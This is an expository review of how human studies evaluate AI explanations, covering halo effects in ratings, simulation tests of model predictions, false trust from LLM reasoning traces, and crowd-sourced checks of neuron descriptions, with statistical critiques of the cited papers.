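Correlations alone can't separate these causes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, warns that raw correlations between traits mostly reflect real differences in ability, since good writers tend to be good at several things. It estimates the halo that remains after a statistical model accounts for those differences. For the same human raters, the estimates ranged from 0 to 0.26 with one calibration of the model and from 0.36 to 0.59 with another. Adjusting the ratings afterward is evidently too unreliable to separate the causes, so a rating study has to be designed differently.

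Ito and Kashima (2024) used a better design in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*. Crowd workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on five criteria, such as coherence and writing style. In one condition they rated a single criterion per task, and in the other they rated all five together. If rating the criteria together makes a worker's impression of one influence their scores on the others, the five scores for the same text should be closer together in the second condition.

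When workers rated all five criteria in one task instead of in separate tasks, the average variance between a worker's scores for one text fell from 0.54 to 0.34 for the reviews and from 0.56 to 0.40 for the profiles, while the average scores hardly changed. Some of this drop may not be due to the halo effect. Workers did the single-criterion tasks on different days, and anyone whose mood or standards shifted in between would give more varied scores. The separate tasks also cost twice as much, at two cents for each criterion compared with five cents for all five.

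Separate tasks do not completely remove the halo effect. Ito and Kashima note that a worker asked only about writing style may still answer from a general impression of the text, and that some workers took part in several of the tasks.

For CounterEval, a researcher could divide the respondents into eight groups of about 25 and have each group rate all 30 scenarios on one criterion. If scenarios that one group finds feasible are also the ones that another group finds consistent, nobody can have carried a rating across. A further group would rate all eight criteria, and the amount by which its correlations were higher would estimate the effect of asking everything together. (The groups must be equally large, because averages from fewer people are noisier and noise lowers correlations.)

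To also detect whether general impressions affect the ratings, the researcher would change one quality and keep the others the same. For example, half the respondents could read a suggestion in plain English and the other half the same suggestion in clumsy English. The suggested action is equally feasible in both versions, so a lower feasibility rating for the clumsy one would be a halo effect.

If the correlations are mostly a halo effect, asking eight questions yields little more information than asking one. If they are mostly real, the separate scores are accurate, but a study needs scenarios that are good in one way and bad in another to show which quality people care about. The problem also arises with unaltered explanations. Liedeker and colleagues asked five questions about such explanations, and a single component accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers. They averaged the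 five answers into one score.

### What predicts satisfaction

The 2025 study of the CounterEval ratings asks which criteria go with overall satisfaction. It uses the 5,880 sets of ratings from the 196 remaining respondents and fits a linear equation, in which satisfaction is roughly

0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness

plus smaller terms for the other four criteria. A respondent who rated feasibility one point higher, with everything else equal, therefore tended to rate satisfaction about a third of a point higher. The equation accounts for 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust it still accounts for 58%, and completeness becomes the strongest predictor.

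It is believable that feasibility and trust come first, since people who read advice presumably want to know whether they can follow it and whether it will work. The 76% is less impressive than it looks, because the same person gave all eight ratings within a minute or two, and a halo effect would also make satisfaction easy to predict. The definitions also overlap, since satisfaction is about explaining how to reach a different outcome, completeness is about explaining how to achieve the outcome, and trust is about whether the changes would bring it about. Domnich and colleagues also tested the equation on scenarios they had not used to fit it, and it still accounted for 72%. This shows that the pattern is not peculiar to a few scenarios, but it doesn't rule out a halo effect, because the predictors and the satisfaction ratings still came from the same people. Predicting one group's satisfaction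 from another group's ratings would be a harder test.

Fairness has a coefficient of only 0.02 in the equation, but it may still matter to people. Every scenario with low fairness also had low satisfaction, and suggestions that depend on age or gender are usually infeasible too, so feasibility may already account for fairness's effect. To separate the two, the study would have needed suggestions that were easy to follow but unfair.

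The study probably found complexity largely independent of satisfaction because its equation assumes a linear relationship between them, although the ideal complexity rating is 0 on a scale from −2 to 2. If satisfaction is highest at 0 and falls on both sides, the fitted line can be almost flat. The study's charts show this pattern, with satisfied respondents mostly near 0 and dissatisfied ones more often at the extremes. Distance from 0 would have been a better predictor.

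The researchers also report that ratings were related to experience with machine learning (p = 0.030) and to a medical background (p = 0.016). But they tested six background characteristics, and neither result meets the threshold of 0.008 that the usual correction for six tests gives. Only 25 of the 206 respondents had any medical background.

### Satisfaction compared with accuracy

High ratings matter less if they don't come with better understanding. Warren and colleagues measured both in an experiment with 127 people on Prolific, who learned about a fictional app that decides whether drivers are over the legal alcohol limit, based on their weight, gender, drinks, drinking time and whether they have eaten. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each, then judged 40 more without feedback.

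After each of the first 40 answers, one group saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units of alcohol instead of four. Another group saw a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"). The control group saw only the outcome ("John is over the limit"). At the end, everybody filled in questionnaires on satisfaction and trust, each with eight statements and a possible total of 8 to 40.

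| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactual explanations were much more satisfied than people who saw causal ones, and trusted the app more. They were only 2.2 percentage points more accurate, which could easily be chance (p = 0.245), but they were significantly more accurate than the control group, by 4.6 points. The causal group was slightly more accurate than the control group and gave lower ratings on both questionnaires, but none of these differences was significant.

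A researcher who collected only the ratings would have concluded that counterfactual explanations are far better than causal ones. The control group's score also casts some doubt on the ratings, because these people received no reasons but still gave about 26 out of 40 to statements such as "From the explanation, I understand how the app works."

The two studies measure different kinds of trust, so a high score on one doesn't imply a high score on the other. In CounterEval, trust is the belief that a suggested change would work, while in this experiment it is confidence in the app, including its reliability and speed.

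### The same criteria for edited news

In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and Feldhus reused three CounterEval criteria for a different kind of text. In their system, iFlip, a language model edits a news article until a classifier assigns it to another topic, for example sports instead of business. Three people rated the edits that iFlip and two older methods made to ten articles, on scales from 1 to 6.

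| Method | Completeness | Satisfaction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| FIZLE | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| iFlip | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 |

The differences are large enough to suggest that iFlip did better, even with only ten articles. Its smallest lead, 1.43 points over FIZLE on feasibility, is about two standard errors if each article is treated as one independent unit. But ten articles from one dataset are a narrow basis for a general claim, and Wang and colleagues list the small scale as a limitation.

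The raters agreed well, especially on satisfaction and feasibility, but the instructions probably helped by including sample edits with recommended scores. One sample changed "international security" to "international sports security", which left the classifier's answer the same, and its recommended satisfaction score was 1 or 2. Raters who followed this were partly scoring whether the edit had changed the topic, which validity already measures. In the automatic tests on this dataset, the version of iFlip that people rated changed the classifier's answer for 73% to 90% of articles, depending on the language model, compared with 16% to 53% for the two older methods.

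The meaning of feasibility also changed. The definition still mentions practical and realistic actions, but nobody acts on an edited news article. For example, the instructions recommend a low score for changing a report that Apple won an innovation award to "Apple Inc. won the World Cup", because a company can't win it. Raters were therefore judging whether the edited story could be true. By that standard, a report that a 42-year-old got a loan would be feasible, even though the 45-year-old applicant can't become younger.

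## Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model or catch its errors

Researchers can also give people a task with right and wrong answers, rather than ask for their opinions, and check whether an explanation improves their scores. Warren and colleagues did this with the drink-driving app and found that the explanations people liked much better barely improved their predictions.

Studies commonly ask people either to predict a model's answer or to judge whether an answer they are shown is right. An explanation can help with one task but not the other. For example, someone who knows that a film-review model answers "negative" whenever a review contains the word "husband" can predict its answer to such a review without knowing whether that answer is right.

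### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In forward simulation, also called forward prediction, people guess the model's answer to an input. In counterfactual prediction, they see an input and the model's answer, then guess the model's answer to a changed version of the input. For example, they might guess whether the film-review model would still answer "negative" if the reviewer had gone to the cinema with a sister instead of a husband. People who have read the plausible explanation, "the acting was terrible", will expect the same answer because the acting is no better, while those who have read the faithful explanation, "husband", will correctly expect a different answer.

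If people see an input and its explanation together in a forward prediction test, the explanation can give away the model's answer. Someone who reads "the model answered 'negative' because the acting was terrible" can predict the answer perfectly without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanation methods leak the answer in this way. For example, LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behavior around a single input to estimate how much each word counts, and its output includes the predicted probability of the answer. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs that were explained to them.

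Their own design guards against leaks and against several other ways to score well without understanding the model:

- The inputs in the forward test differ from the ones that come with explanations.
- People first make their predictions without explanations, and the result is the change in accuracy once they have them.
- The model is right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so people who always give the true label score only 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes alter the model's answer, so repeating the original answer also scores 50%.
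- Everybody has to answer every item. If people could skip items, an explanation that applied to only a few inputs would look excellent.

Balancing the inputs matters because most models are usually right. If a model is right 90% of the time, people who know the subject can predict it well without the explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests on familiar data tables, where a language model replaced the human predictor and could score well just by knowing the task. The paper presents a harder test, based on a computer game with three trained AI players. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters, so knowing the game is not enough to predict what a particular player will do.

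### Guessing the answer from highlighted words

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, ran an early forward prediction study on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. Workers saw a film review, or a newsgroup post about Christianity or atheism, with 10 or 20 words highlighted, and guessed how a neural network had classified it. Five workers judged each item, and each was paid three cents per item. About one item in five was a test question with a known answer. Some of these were texts the model had misclassified, included so that workers would understand they had to predict the model's output rather than label the text themselves.

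Nguyen chose the highlights at random or with one of three methods. LIME tests altered copies of the text, and Nguyen tried it with 500 and with 5,000 copies. The omission method deletes one word at a time and measures how much the model's confidence falls. The saliency method measures how sensitive the output is to each word.

| Highlights | Correct guesses, films | Correct guesses, newsgroups |
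|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85% | 76% |
| Omission | 87% | 74% |
| Saliency | 85% | 79% |

The study has no condition without highlights, and random highlights are a poor substitute. The model classified 100 of the 162 film reviews correctly, so workers who ignored the highlights and always recognized the reviewer's opinion would have scored 62%. The actual workers scored 52% with random highlights, probably because they judged by the highlighted words, as the task encouraged, and random words misled them. On film reviews, saliency highlights beat random ones by 33 points but beat the 62% baseline by only 23. For newsgroups, using the equivalent baseline reduces saliency's lead from 17 points to 10.

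The highlights also partly reveal the model's answer, because the methods choose words that support that answer for the text the worker is reading. If "terrific" and "brilliant" are highlighted, the answer is obvious. The scores therefore measure how well the highlights convey the model's answer on one text, and provide little evidence about whether workers could predict its answer on another.

Sometimes people can't tell from the highlighted words which answer the model gave. In one email from the atheism newsgroup, the highlighted words included "thank", "discussions" and "seminary". The model had learned that these words are more common in the Christianity newsgroup, so it answered "Christianity". Workers had no reason to know this and mostly guessed that the model had answered "atheism".

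Nguyen also compared the crowd's accuracy with two automatic measures that delete words in order of their supposed importance. One is the share of words deleted before the model changes its answer, and the other is the average fall in the model's confidence as up to ten words are deleted. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, but the highest was 0.37, and for one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts both measures correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction. The correlations may be low partly because only five workers judged each explanation, so its accuracy score could take only six values (0%, 20% and so on) and was noisy.

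The deletion measures agree better with the crowd's accuracy when both are averaged over many explanations. Nguyen replaced two, four, six or eight of the ten saliency words for each film review with random words. With eight replaced, the average fall in confidence was 0.04 instead of 0.26, and the crowd's accuracy was 65% instead of 86%. The deletion measures can therefore distinguish good methods from bad ones, but they are a weak guide to whether a particular explanation will help a reader.

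In one of their three tasks, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni hid the text and had workers guess the model's answer from at most three words or phrases. They tested nine explanation methods on 100 Amazon product reviews, half of them misclassified, with three Mechanical Turk workers per question. On a scale from −1 to 1, LIME scored 0.74 when the model was right and 0.64 when it was wrong. The single-word version of DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network, scored 0.37 and 0.04, so it would have looked acceptable in a study that used only correct answers.

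### Predicting the answer to a changed input

Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates rather than crowd workers. The students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the model's answers to the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw each input with its true label and the model's answer, and predicted the model's answer to a changed version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

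Besides LIME, the study covers four methods. Anchor gives a condition under which the model's answer will very probably stay the same. Prototype shows the most similar known example. Decision boundary changes the input step by step until the answer changes. Composite combines LIME with the other three. The inputs were short excerpts from film reviews and records of people's incomes. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, from a starting level of 69.7% in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test.

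| Method | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only Prototype's gain of 9.5 points is statistically significant (p = 0.032). When Hase and Bansal split the results by type of data instead, only LIME's gain of 11.3 points on the income records is significant (p = 0.014). Each split involves ten tests. The usual correction for that many tests requires p to be below 0.005, and neither result remains significant after it.

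The researchers attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but participants were also answering the same questions for the second time. Participants improved on the counterfactual test with all five methods, as they would with practice. A control group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

One failure shows why changed inputs are hard to predict. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The changed version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which the model classified as negative. Only seven of 13 predictions made with explanations were right. Anchor's condition for the positive answer was that the word "bittersweet" was present, which leaves open what happens when it is absent. (The changed sentence is also not something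 a reviewer would write, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their changed sentences are like this.)

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formally defines counterfactual prediction for language models that write their own explanations. A person sees an input x, the model's output and its explanation e. For any other input x′, the person's inference h(x′) is either a predicted output or ⊥ if the explanation doesn't allow a prediction. The precision score measures how often the predictions match the model's actual outputs, and the generality score measures how widely the explanation applies.

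Suppose a model says that a candle would not burn on the Moon, because nothing burns without oxygen. A reader can infer that the model will give the same answer about a campfire on Mercury, but cannot infer how it will answer whether the Moon is larger than Mercury. If the model then says that the campfire would burn, the explanation loses precision. The explanation "this candle would not burn on the Moon" is less likely to lead readers to a wrong prediction, because it tells them little about the model's other answers, but it has almost no generality. Generality needs a separate score because people can answer ⊥, meaning that they cannot infer the model's answer. Hase and Bansal dealt with the same problem by requiring people to answer every item.

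Researchers still use counterfactual prediction with language models, for example in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) is the most useful source for recent results with people. Its 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then with it. The researchers changed each of 50 questions in seven ways, for example by replacing "all" with "some" or by adding relevant facts.

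With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 700 predictions in each phase, the two-point gain in accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.6 points if the predictions were independent, so it could easily be chance. The paper's summary that explanations "consistently improve" predictions fits these results much less well than those of the language models that took the same test, which gained 15 to 32 points on average.

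The result also depends heavily on how the question changes. When a word like "all" became "some", people predicted correctly 82% of the time without explanations, which left little room for improvement. When the change reversed an assumption (for example, by supposing that France had a president instead of a king), they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so people must have wrongly expected the model to follow some rule, and the explanations rarely corrected them.

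The volunteers' written reasons show how explanations can help or mislead. One explanation mentioned a program that offers school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to answer a changed question about who is guaranteed lunch. Another compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded from this that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

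### Catching wrong answers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's other two tasks are closer to how people use a model's output. In one, workers saw a product review with highlights from two models that had given the same answer, and chose the more reasonable model. One model was clearly better, with an F1 score of 0.90 against 0.81, but no highlighting method helped workers notice this. The best average score was 0.07, not significantly better than random highlights, and agreement between workers was barely above chance. Workers tended to prefer whichever model had more highlighted passages.

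The remaining task used answers that the model was unsure of. Workers guessed the true class from the evidence and the model's probabilities. With randomly chosen words as evidence, they scored 0.53 when the model was right and −0.43 when it was wrong. They were evidently following the model, since the words gave them little information. Real explanations hardly changed the scores. The nine methods scored from 0.47 to 0.60 when the model was right and from −0.55 to −0.40 when it was wrong.

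Explanations are more useful when people can check them. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether a system had answered a question about a passage correctly. One group saw only the whole passage, a second also saw a highlighted rationale, and a third saw the passage and the rationale with bracketed notes explaining what its words refer to. For the question of who revived Eshmun, the rationale with its note is "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun". Without the note, a rater would have to search the passage for the goddess's name.

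The study used 470 questions, half of them with wrong answers, and collected 18 ratings per question in each condition. The researchers included only questions that three versions of their system answered identically, so every group judged the same answers and differences between groups could not come from the answers. Each rater worked in only one condition.

Raters without a rationale took a median of 322 seconds per set of five questions. Raters with highlights were about 21 seconds faster, and raters with highlights and notes were about 36 seconds faster. Both groups were also significantly more accurate than the group without a rationale, so the gain in speed didn't come from carelessness, such as accepting every answer that had a highlight.

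The gains in accuracy were probably small. Eisenstein and colleagues report increases in log-odds of 0.24 for highlights alone and 0.16 for highlights with notes, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for an accuracy of p. If raters were right 75% of the time without a rationale, these increases would bring them to about 79% and 78%. From any starting level, an increase of 0.24 would raise accuracy by at most six percentage points. Raters were somewhat faster and somewhat less accurate with notes than with highlights alone, but neither difference was significant.

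### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check the answer. They recruited high school graduates on Prolific and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Participants decided whether each answer was correct, and four of the eight were wrong.

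There were 25 participants in each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer and the full reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote before answering
- the answer and a summary of the trace
- the answer and an argument for it, which another model wrote afterwards
- the answer and a dual explanation, with arguments for and against it

Each participant received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The bonus gave participants only a weak reason to think, because random guessing would earn about $1 in bonuses and the most accurate groups averaged about $1.21.

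The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a participant accepts five answers and two of them are wrong, false trust is 40%. They define "misjudgment" as the share of wrong answers that people accept. If four of the eight answers are wrong and the participant accepts two of those, misjudgment is 50%.

We can calculate misjudgment, the share of wrong answers that participants accepted, from the overall acceptance rate and false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With reasoning traces, participants accepted 64.5% of answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong, so they accepted about 27 wrong answers out of every 100 answers (0.645 × 0.419 × 100). Since 50 of every 100 answers were wrong, misjudgment was 27/50, or 54%. With the answer only, participants accepted 57.3% of answers, and 47.3% of those were wrong, which also gives a misjudgment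 of 54%.

| Condition | All answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
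| Dual explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 60.4% |

(The last column uses the figures from the paper's appendix, which match the acceptance rates. Some of the accuracies in its main tables are slightly different.)

The paper's main claim is that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The table doesn't support this for traces. Participants who saw traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than those who saw only the answer, and the same share of the wrong ones. The claim fits one-sided arguments a little better, because acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and four points for wrong ones.

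False trust was highest in the answer-only condition, at 47.3%, and lower with all four kinds of explanation. Yet the paper states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, and that only the dual explanation had less. A footnote acknowledges that the answer-only condition had the highest false trust and suggests that participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own.

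False trust can fall even if people become no better at noticing mistakes. If q is the share of the model's answers that are right, M the share of wrong answers that people accept and C the share of right answers that they accept, then

false trust = (1 − q)M / ((1 − q)M + qC).

Traces left M at 54% and raised C from 60% to 75%, so false trust fell because people accepted more right answers. False trust also depends strongly on how often the model is right. If the model were right 90% of the time, people who accepted every answer would have a false trust of only 10%, despite a misjudgment of 100%. Researchers should therefore report M and C separately, along with q.

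Palod and colleagues run significance tests only against the dual explanation. They don't test traces or one-sided arguments against the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to support the headline claim. The table allows a rough check, since it covers about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong answers per condition. If the judgments are independent, the estimated effect of traces is a 15-point increase in acceptance of right answers, give or take 13 points, and almost no change for wrong answers, give or take 14. A study of this size could therefore miss a noticeable increase or decrease in how often traces lead people to accept wrong answers.

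The tests give some support to the dual explanation. In a regression that accounts for differences between participants and between problems, people who saw the dual explanation judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument (p = 0.017). But the researchers ran four such tests for each outcome, and neither p-value is below 0.0125, the threshold after the usual correction for four tests. The paper estimates the difference in accuracy at 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

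The regression's intervals also look too narrow. For accuracy, it gives an odds ratio of 0.72 (interval 0.53 to 0.97) for the answer alone against the dual explanation. In the raw counts, 102 of 192 judgments were correct with the answer alone and 116 of 192 with the dual explanation. Treating all judgments as independent, these counts give an odds ratio of 0.74 (interval 0.50 to 1.11). Accounting for repeated judgments by the same person would normally widen the interval further.

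The dual explanation is not clearly better than the trace either. Their accuracies are nearly equal, at 60.4% and 60.5%. One of the paper's reasons for preferring the dual explanation is a combined score, F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R), where P is the share of accepted answers that are right and R is the share of right answers that people accept. This score gives more weight to P, and the paper reports 0.606 for the dual explanation and 0.589 for the trace. But the paper's own values for the trace, P = 0.579 and R = 0.760, give 0.608, slightly above the dual explanation's score.

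The two explanations seem to lead to different mistakes. People who saw the dual explanation accepted wrong answers seven percentage points less often than people who saw the trace, but they also accepted right answers seven points less often. If these differences are real, the dual explanation is better when accepting a wrong answer does a lot of harm, and the trace is better when the model is usually right and rejecting a right answer is harmful.

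Participants' knowledge may matter too. Among those who thought they might solve a problem with more time, accuracy was highest with the dual explanation, at 64.0%. Among those who said they could not solve it, the trace led to the highest accuracy, at 58.9%, and the lowest false trust, at 43.9%. These groups are smaller still, so the pattern only justifies asking about familiarity in a larger study.

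Such a study would need about 390 judgments of wrong answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share of wrong answers accepted, when that share is near 50%. If each person judges four wrong answers, that means nearly 100 participants per condition instead of 25, and more if some people tend to accept everything.

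## Checking descriptions of single neurons across many inputs

A neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each input. A description such as "fires on lizards" means that the activation is high for pictures of lizards and low for other pictures. Checking this takes more than one example, so the tasks in the earlier sections can't be used without changes.

Crowd workers usually see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. In *Network Dissection* (2017), workers saw 15 images with the most activating regions highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of those regions. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) used the ten most activating images and a five-point scale, with three workers per neuron. Its descriptions averaged 3.57, while descriptions picked at random from the list of concepts averaged 2.61, not far below the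 middle of the scale. A middling score is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate.

A more serious problem is which inputs the workers see. Suppose a neuron responds to the colour green, and the dataset has only eight images.

| Image | Activation | Lizard? | Green? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lizard on a leaf | 10 | yes | yes |
| Green lizard on a branch | 9 | yes | yes |
| Green lizard on grass | 8 | yes | yes |
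| Green frog | 5 | no | yes |
| Fern | 4 | no | yes |
| Brown lizard | 0 | yes | no |
| Grey lizard | 0 | yes | no |
| Red car | 0 | no | no |

Workers who see only the top three images will approve "lizards", and they would approve "green things" just as readily. The test leaves out the four images that would expose the mistake. The frog and the fern activate the neuron weakly, and the brown and grey lizards don't activate it at all.

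*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that the top-activation test measures only recall, here the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Making a description broader can never lower its recall, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on pets.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. Within one dataset, the top sentences often had an obvious pattern, but the pattern differed between datasets. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neurons fire on all the texts that match their GPT-4-written descriptions and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. *Towards Utilising a Range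 of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* finds that labelling neurons by their extreme activations misses information in weaker activations.

### A score over the whole dataset

An obvious repair is to add some random images to the top ones. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) did this in a study with 21 participants, who scored five top images and five random ones for each of two neurons. (Even that took them 25 minutes on average, because they scored 16 patches of every image.)

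Random images rarely include the ones that a description covers by mistake. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested this by taking correct descriptions and adding false matches at random until each description covered twice as many inputs, which should lower a sensible score. With 25 top images and 25 random ones, the score fell for only about 60% of the real neurons they tested. If a neuron fires on 0.2% of the images and its description covers another 0.2% by mistake, 25 random images have only a 5% chance of including any of those mistakes.

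In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people read a description and two texts chosen to be similar, one that strongly activates the unit and one that doesn't activate it at all, and pick the text that the description fits better. Three annotators judged 50 pairs each and averaged 43.67 correct with the paper's own descriptions, compared with 31.67 for one rival method and 25 for guessing. This test penalizes broad descriptions, because they fit both texts, but it ignores weak activations.

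Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, ask workers something simpler. Each worker sees a description and 15 images, and selects the images that contain the concept. Workers never see the activations. The score is the correlation between their labels and the neuron's activation over the whole dataset:

ρ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μ(a)) (cᵢ − μ(c)) / (σ(a) σ(c))

Here n is the number of images, aᵢ is the activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The means are μ and the standard deviations are σ. For each image, we take the activation and the label, subtract each one's mean, and multiply the results. We then average these products over all the images and divide by the two standard deviations, which puts the result between −1 and 1.

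For the eight images above, correlation gives "lizards" 0.30 and "green things" 0.89, although each description matches five images. Correlation also did well in tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng. When they made correct descriptions cover twice as many inputs, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons, while recall never did. On neurons whose function they already knew, correlation distinguished right descriptions from wrong ones better than the other scores they compared.

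The drawback is the cost. Each task of 15 images costs $0.06 including Amazon's fee, or 0.4 cents per judgement. Checking a single description with three judgements on each of 50,000 images costs $600.

### Choosing which images to label

Labelling a random sample would be cheaper, but it fails for rare concepts. Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 images contain an ibex. A random sample of 180 images will contain no ibex about five times out of six, and then there is no correlation to calculate. Importance sampling solves this by choosing informative images more often and correcting for it afterwards:

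1. A model called SigLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, guesses whether each image in the dataset contains the concept.
2. For each image, the researchers multiply the activation's distance from its average by the guess's distance from its average. The larger the product (ignoring its sign), the more often they draw the image, because such images affect the correlation most.
3. One fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over the dataset, so that every image has some chance of selection even if SigLIP is wrong about it.
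4. In the calculation, each image gets the weight p/q, where p is its chance under purely random sampling and q is the chance it actually had.

If this procedure draws ibex pictures 100 times as often as random sampling would, the 180 images will include about 18 of them. Each then counts only a hundredth as much, so the estimate doesn't exaggerate how common ibexes are.

Oikarinen and colleagues find that this sampling method reaches a given accuracy with about 13 times fewer images, though the first version of their study, in 2025, estimated about 30 times fewer. The saving depends heavily on whether SigLIP recognizes the concept, so it comes mostly on concepts that a machine could have labelled without people. For about half of the neurons in one network, SigLIP recognized the concept almost perfectly, and the average relative error of the estimated correlation fell from 68% with random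 sampling to 9%. *Beyond Top Activations* reports in its supplement that SigLIP did little better than chance for about a tenth of the neurons, and that the error for these was 27% with either kind of sampling.

Workers provide all the labels, and the weights correct for the uneven selection of images, so a bad guess by SigLIP makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Researchers without such a model can use the activations alone, drawing images in proportion to the squared difference between each image's activation and the average. This also clearly beat random sampling, though by less.

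### Combining noisy ratings

Even a modest rate of worker error can badly distort the results for rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues now estimate that a Mechanical Turk worker answers incorrectly about 23% of the time, up from the 13% they used in the 2025 version.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images contain the concept, that three workers judge each image, and that each worker is wrong 23% of the time. The majority will correctly mark about 43 of the 50, but it will also mark about 128 of the other 950, so about three quarters of the marked images won't contain the concept. Majority voting is much less harmful for written explanations, where workers say "yes" to a large share of the items.

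The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, the probability that an image contains the concept before anybody has looked at it, and updates it with each rating. With error rate η, the rule is

odds after the ratings = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes − no),

where the odds are again p/(1 − p). At an error rate of 23%, every "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.35, and every "no" divides them by the same number. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the figures in use now and for the earlier ones.

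| Ratings | 23% error, 5% prior | 13% error, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 15% | 6% |
| Two "yes" | 37% | 31% |
| Three "yes" | 66% | 75% |

With the 2025 figures, even two workers who agree that an image contains the concept are more likely to be wrong than right. If two of three workers say "yes", the "no" cancels one "yes", leaving the same probability as a single "yes", 15% or 6%. A majority vote would record that image as a certain match. The Bayesian method uses the probability as cᵢ, so a unanimous "yes" counts several times as much as a two-to-one majority.

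The 5% prior is a rough choice. Images selected partly with SigLIP are more likely than average to contain the concept, so their prior should arguably be higher. The exact value hardly affects the results, because changing the prior mostly rescales all the probabilities together, and correlation doesn't depend on scale. Priors between 2% and 20% worked about equally well.

I worry more about the assumption that workers err independently. If the description is "Alpine ibex" and the photo shows a similar goat, three workers may all say "yes" for the same reason. Their answers then carry no more information than one answer, so the probability should be 15%, but the rule gives 66%. The rule also assumes that workers wrongly select an image as often as they overlook one. That seems doubtful, because a careless worker can finish the task by selecting nothing.

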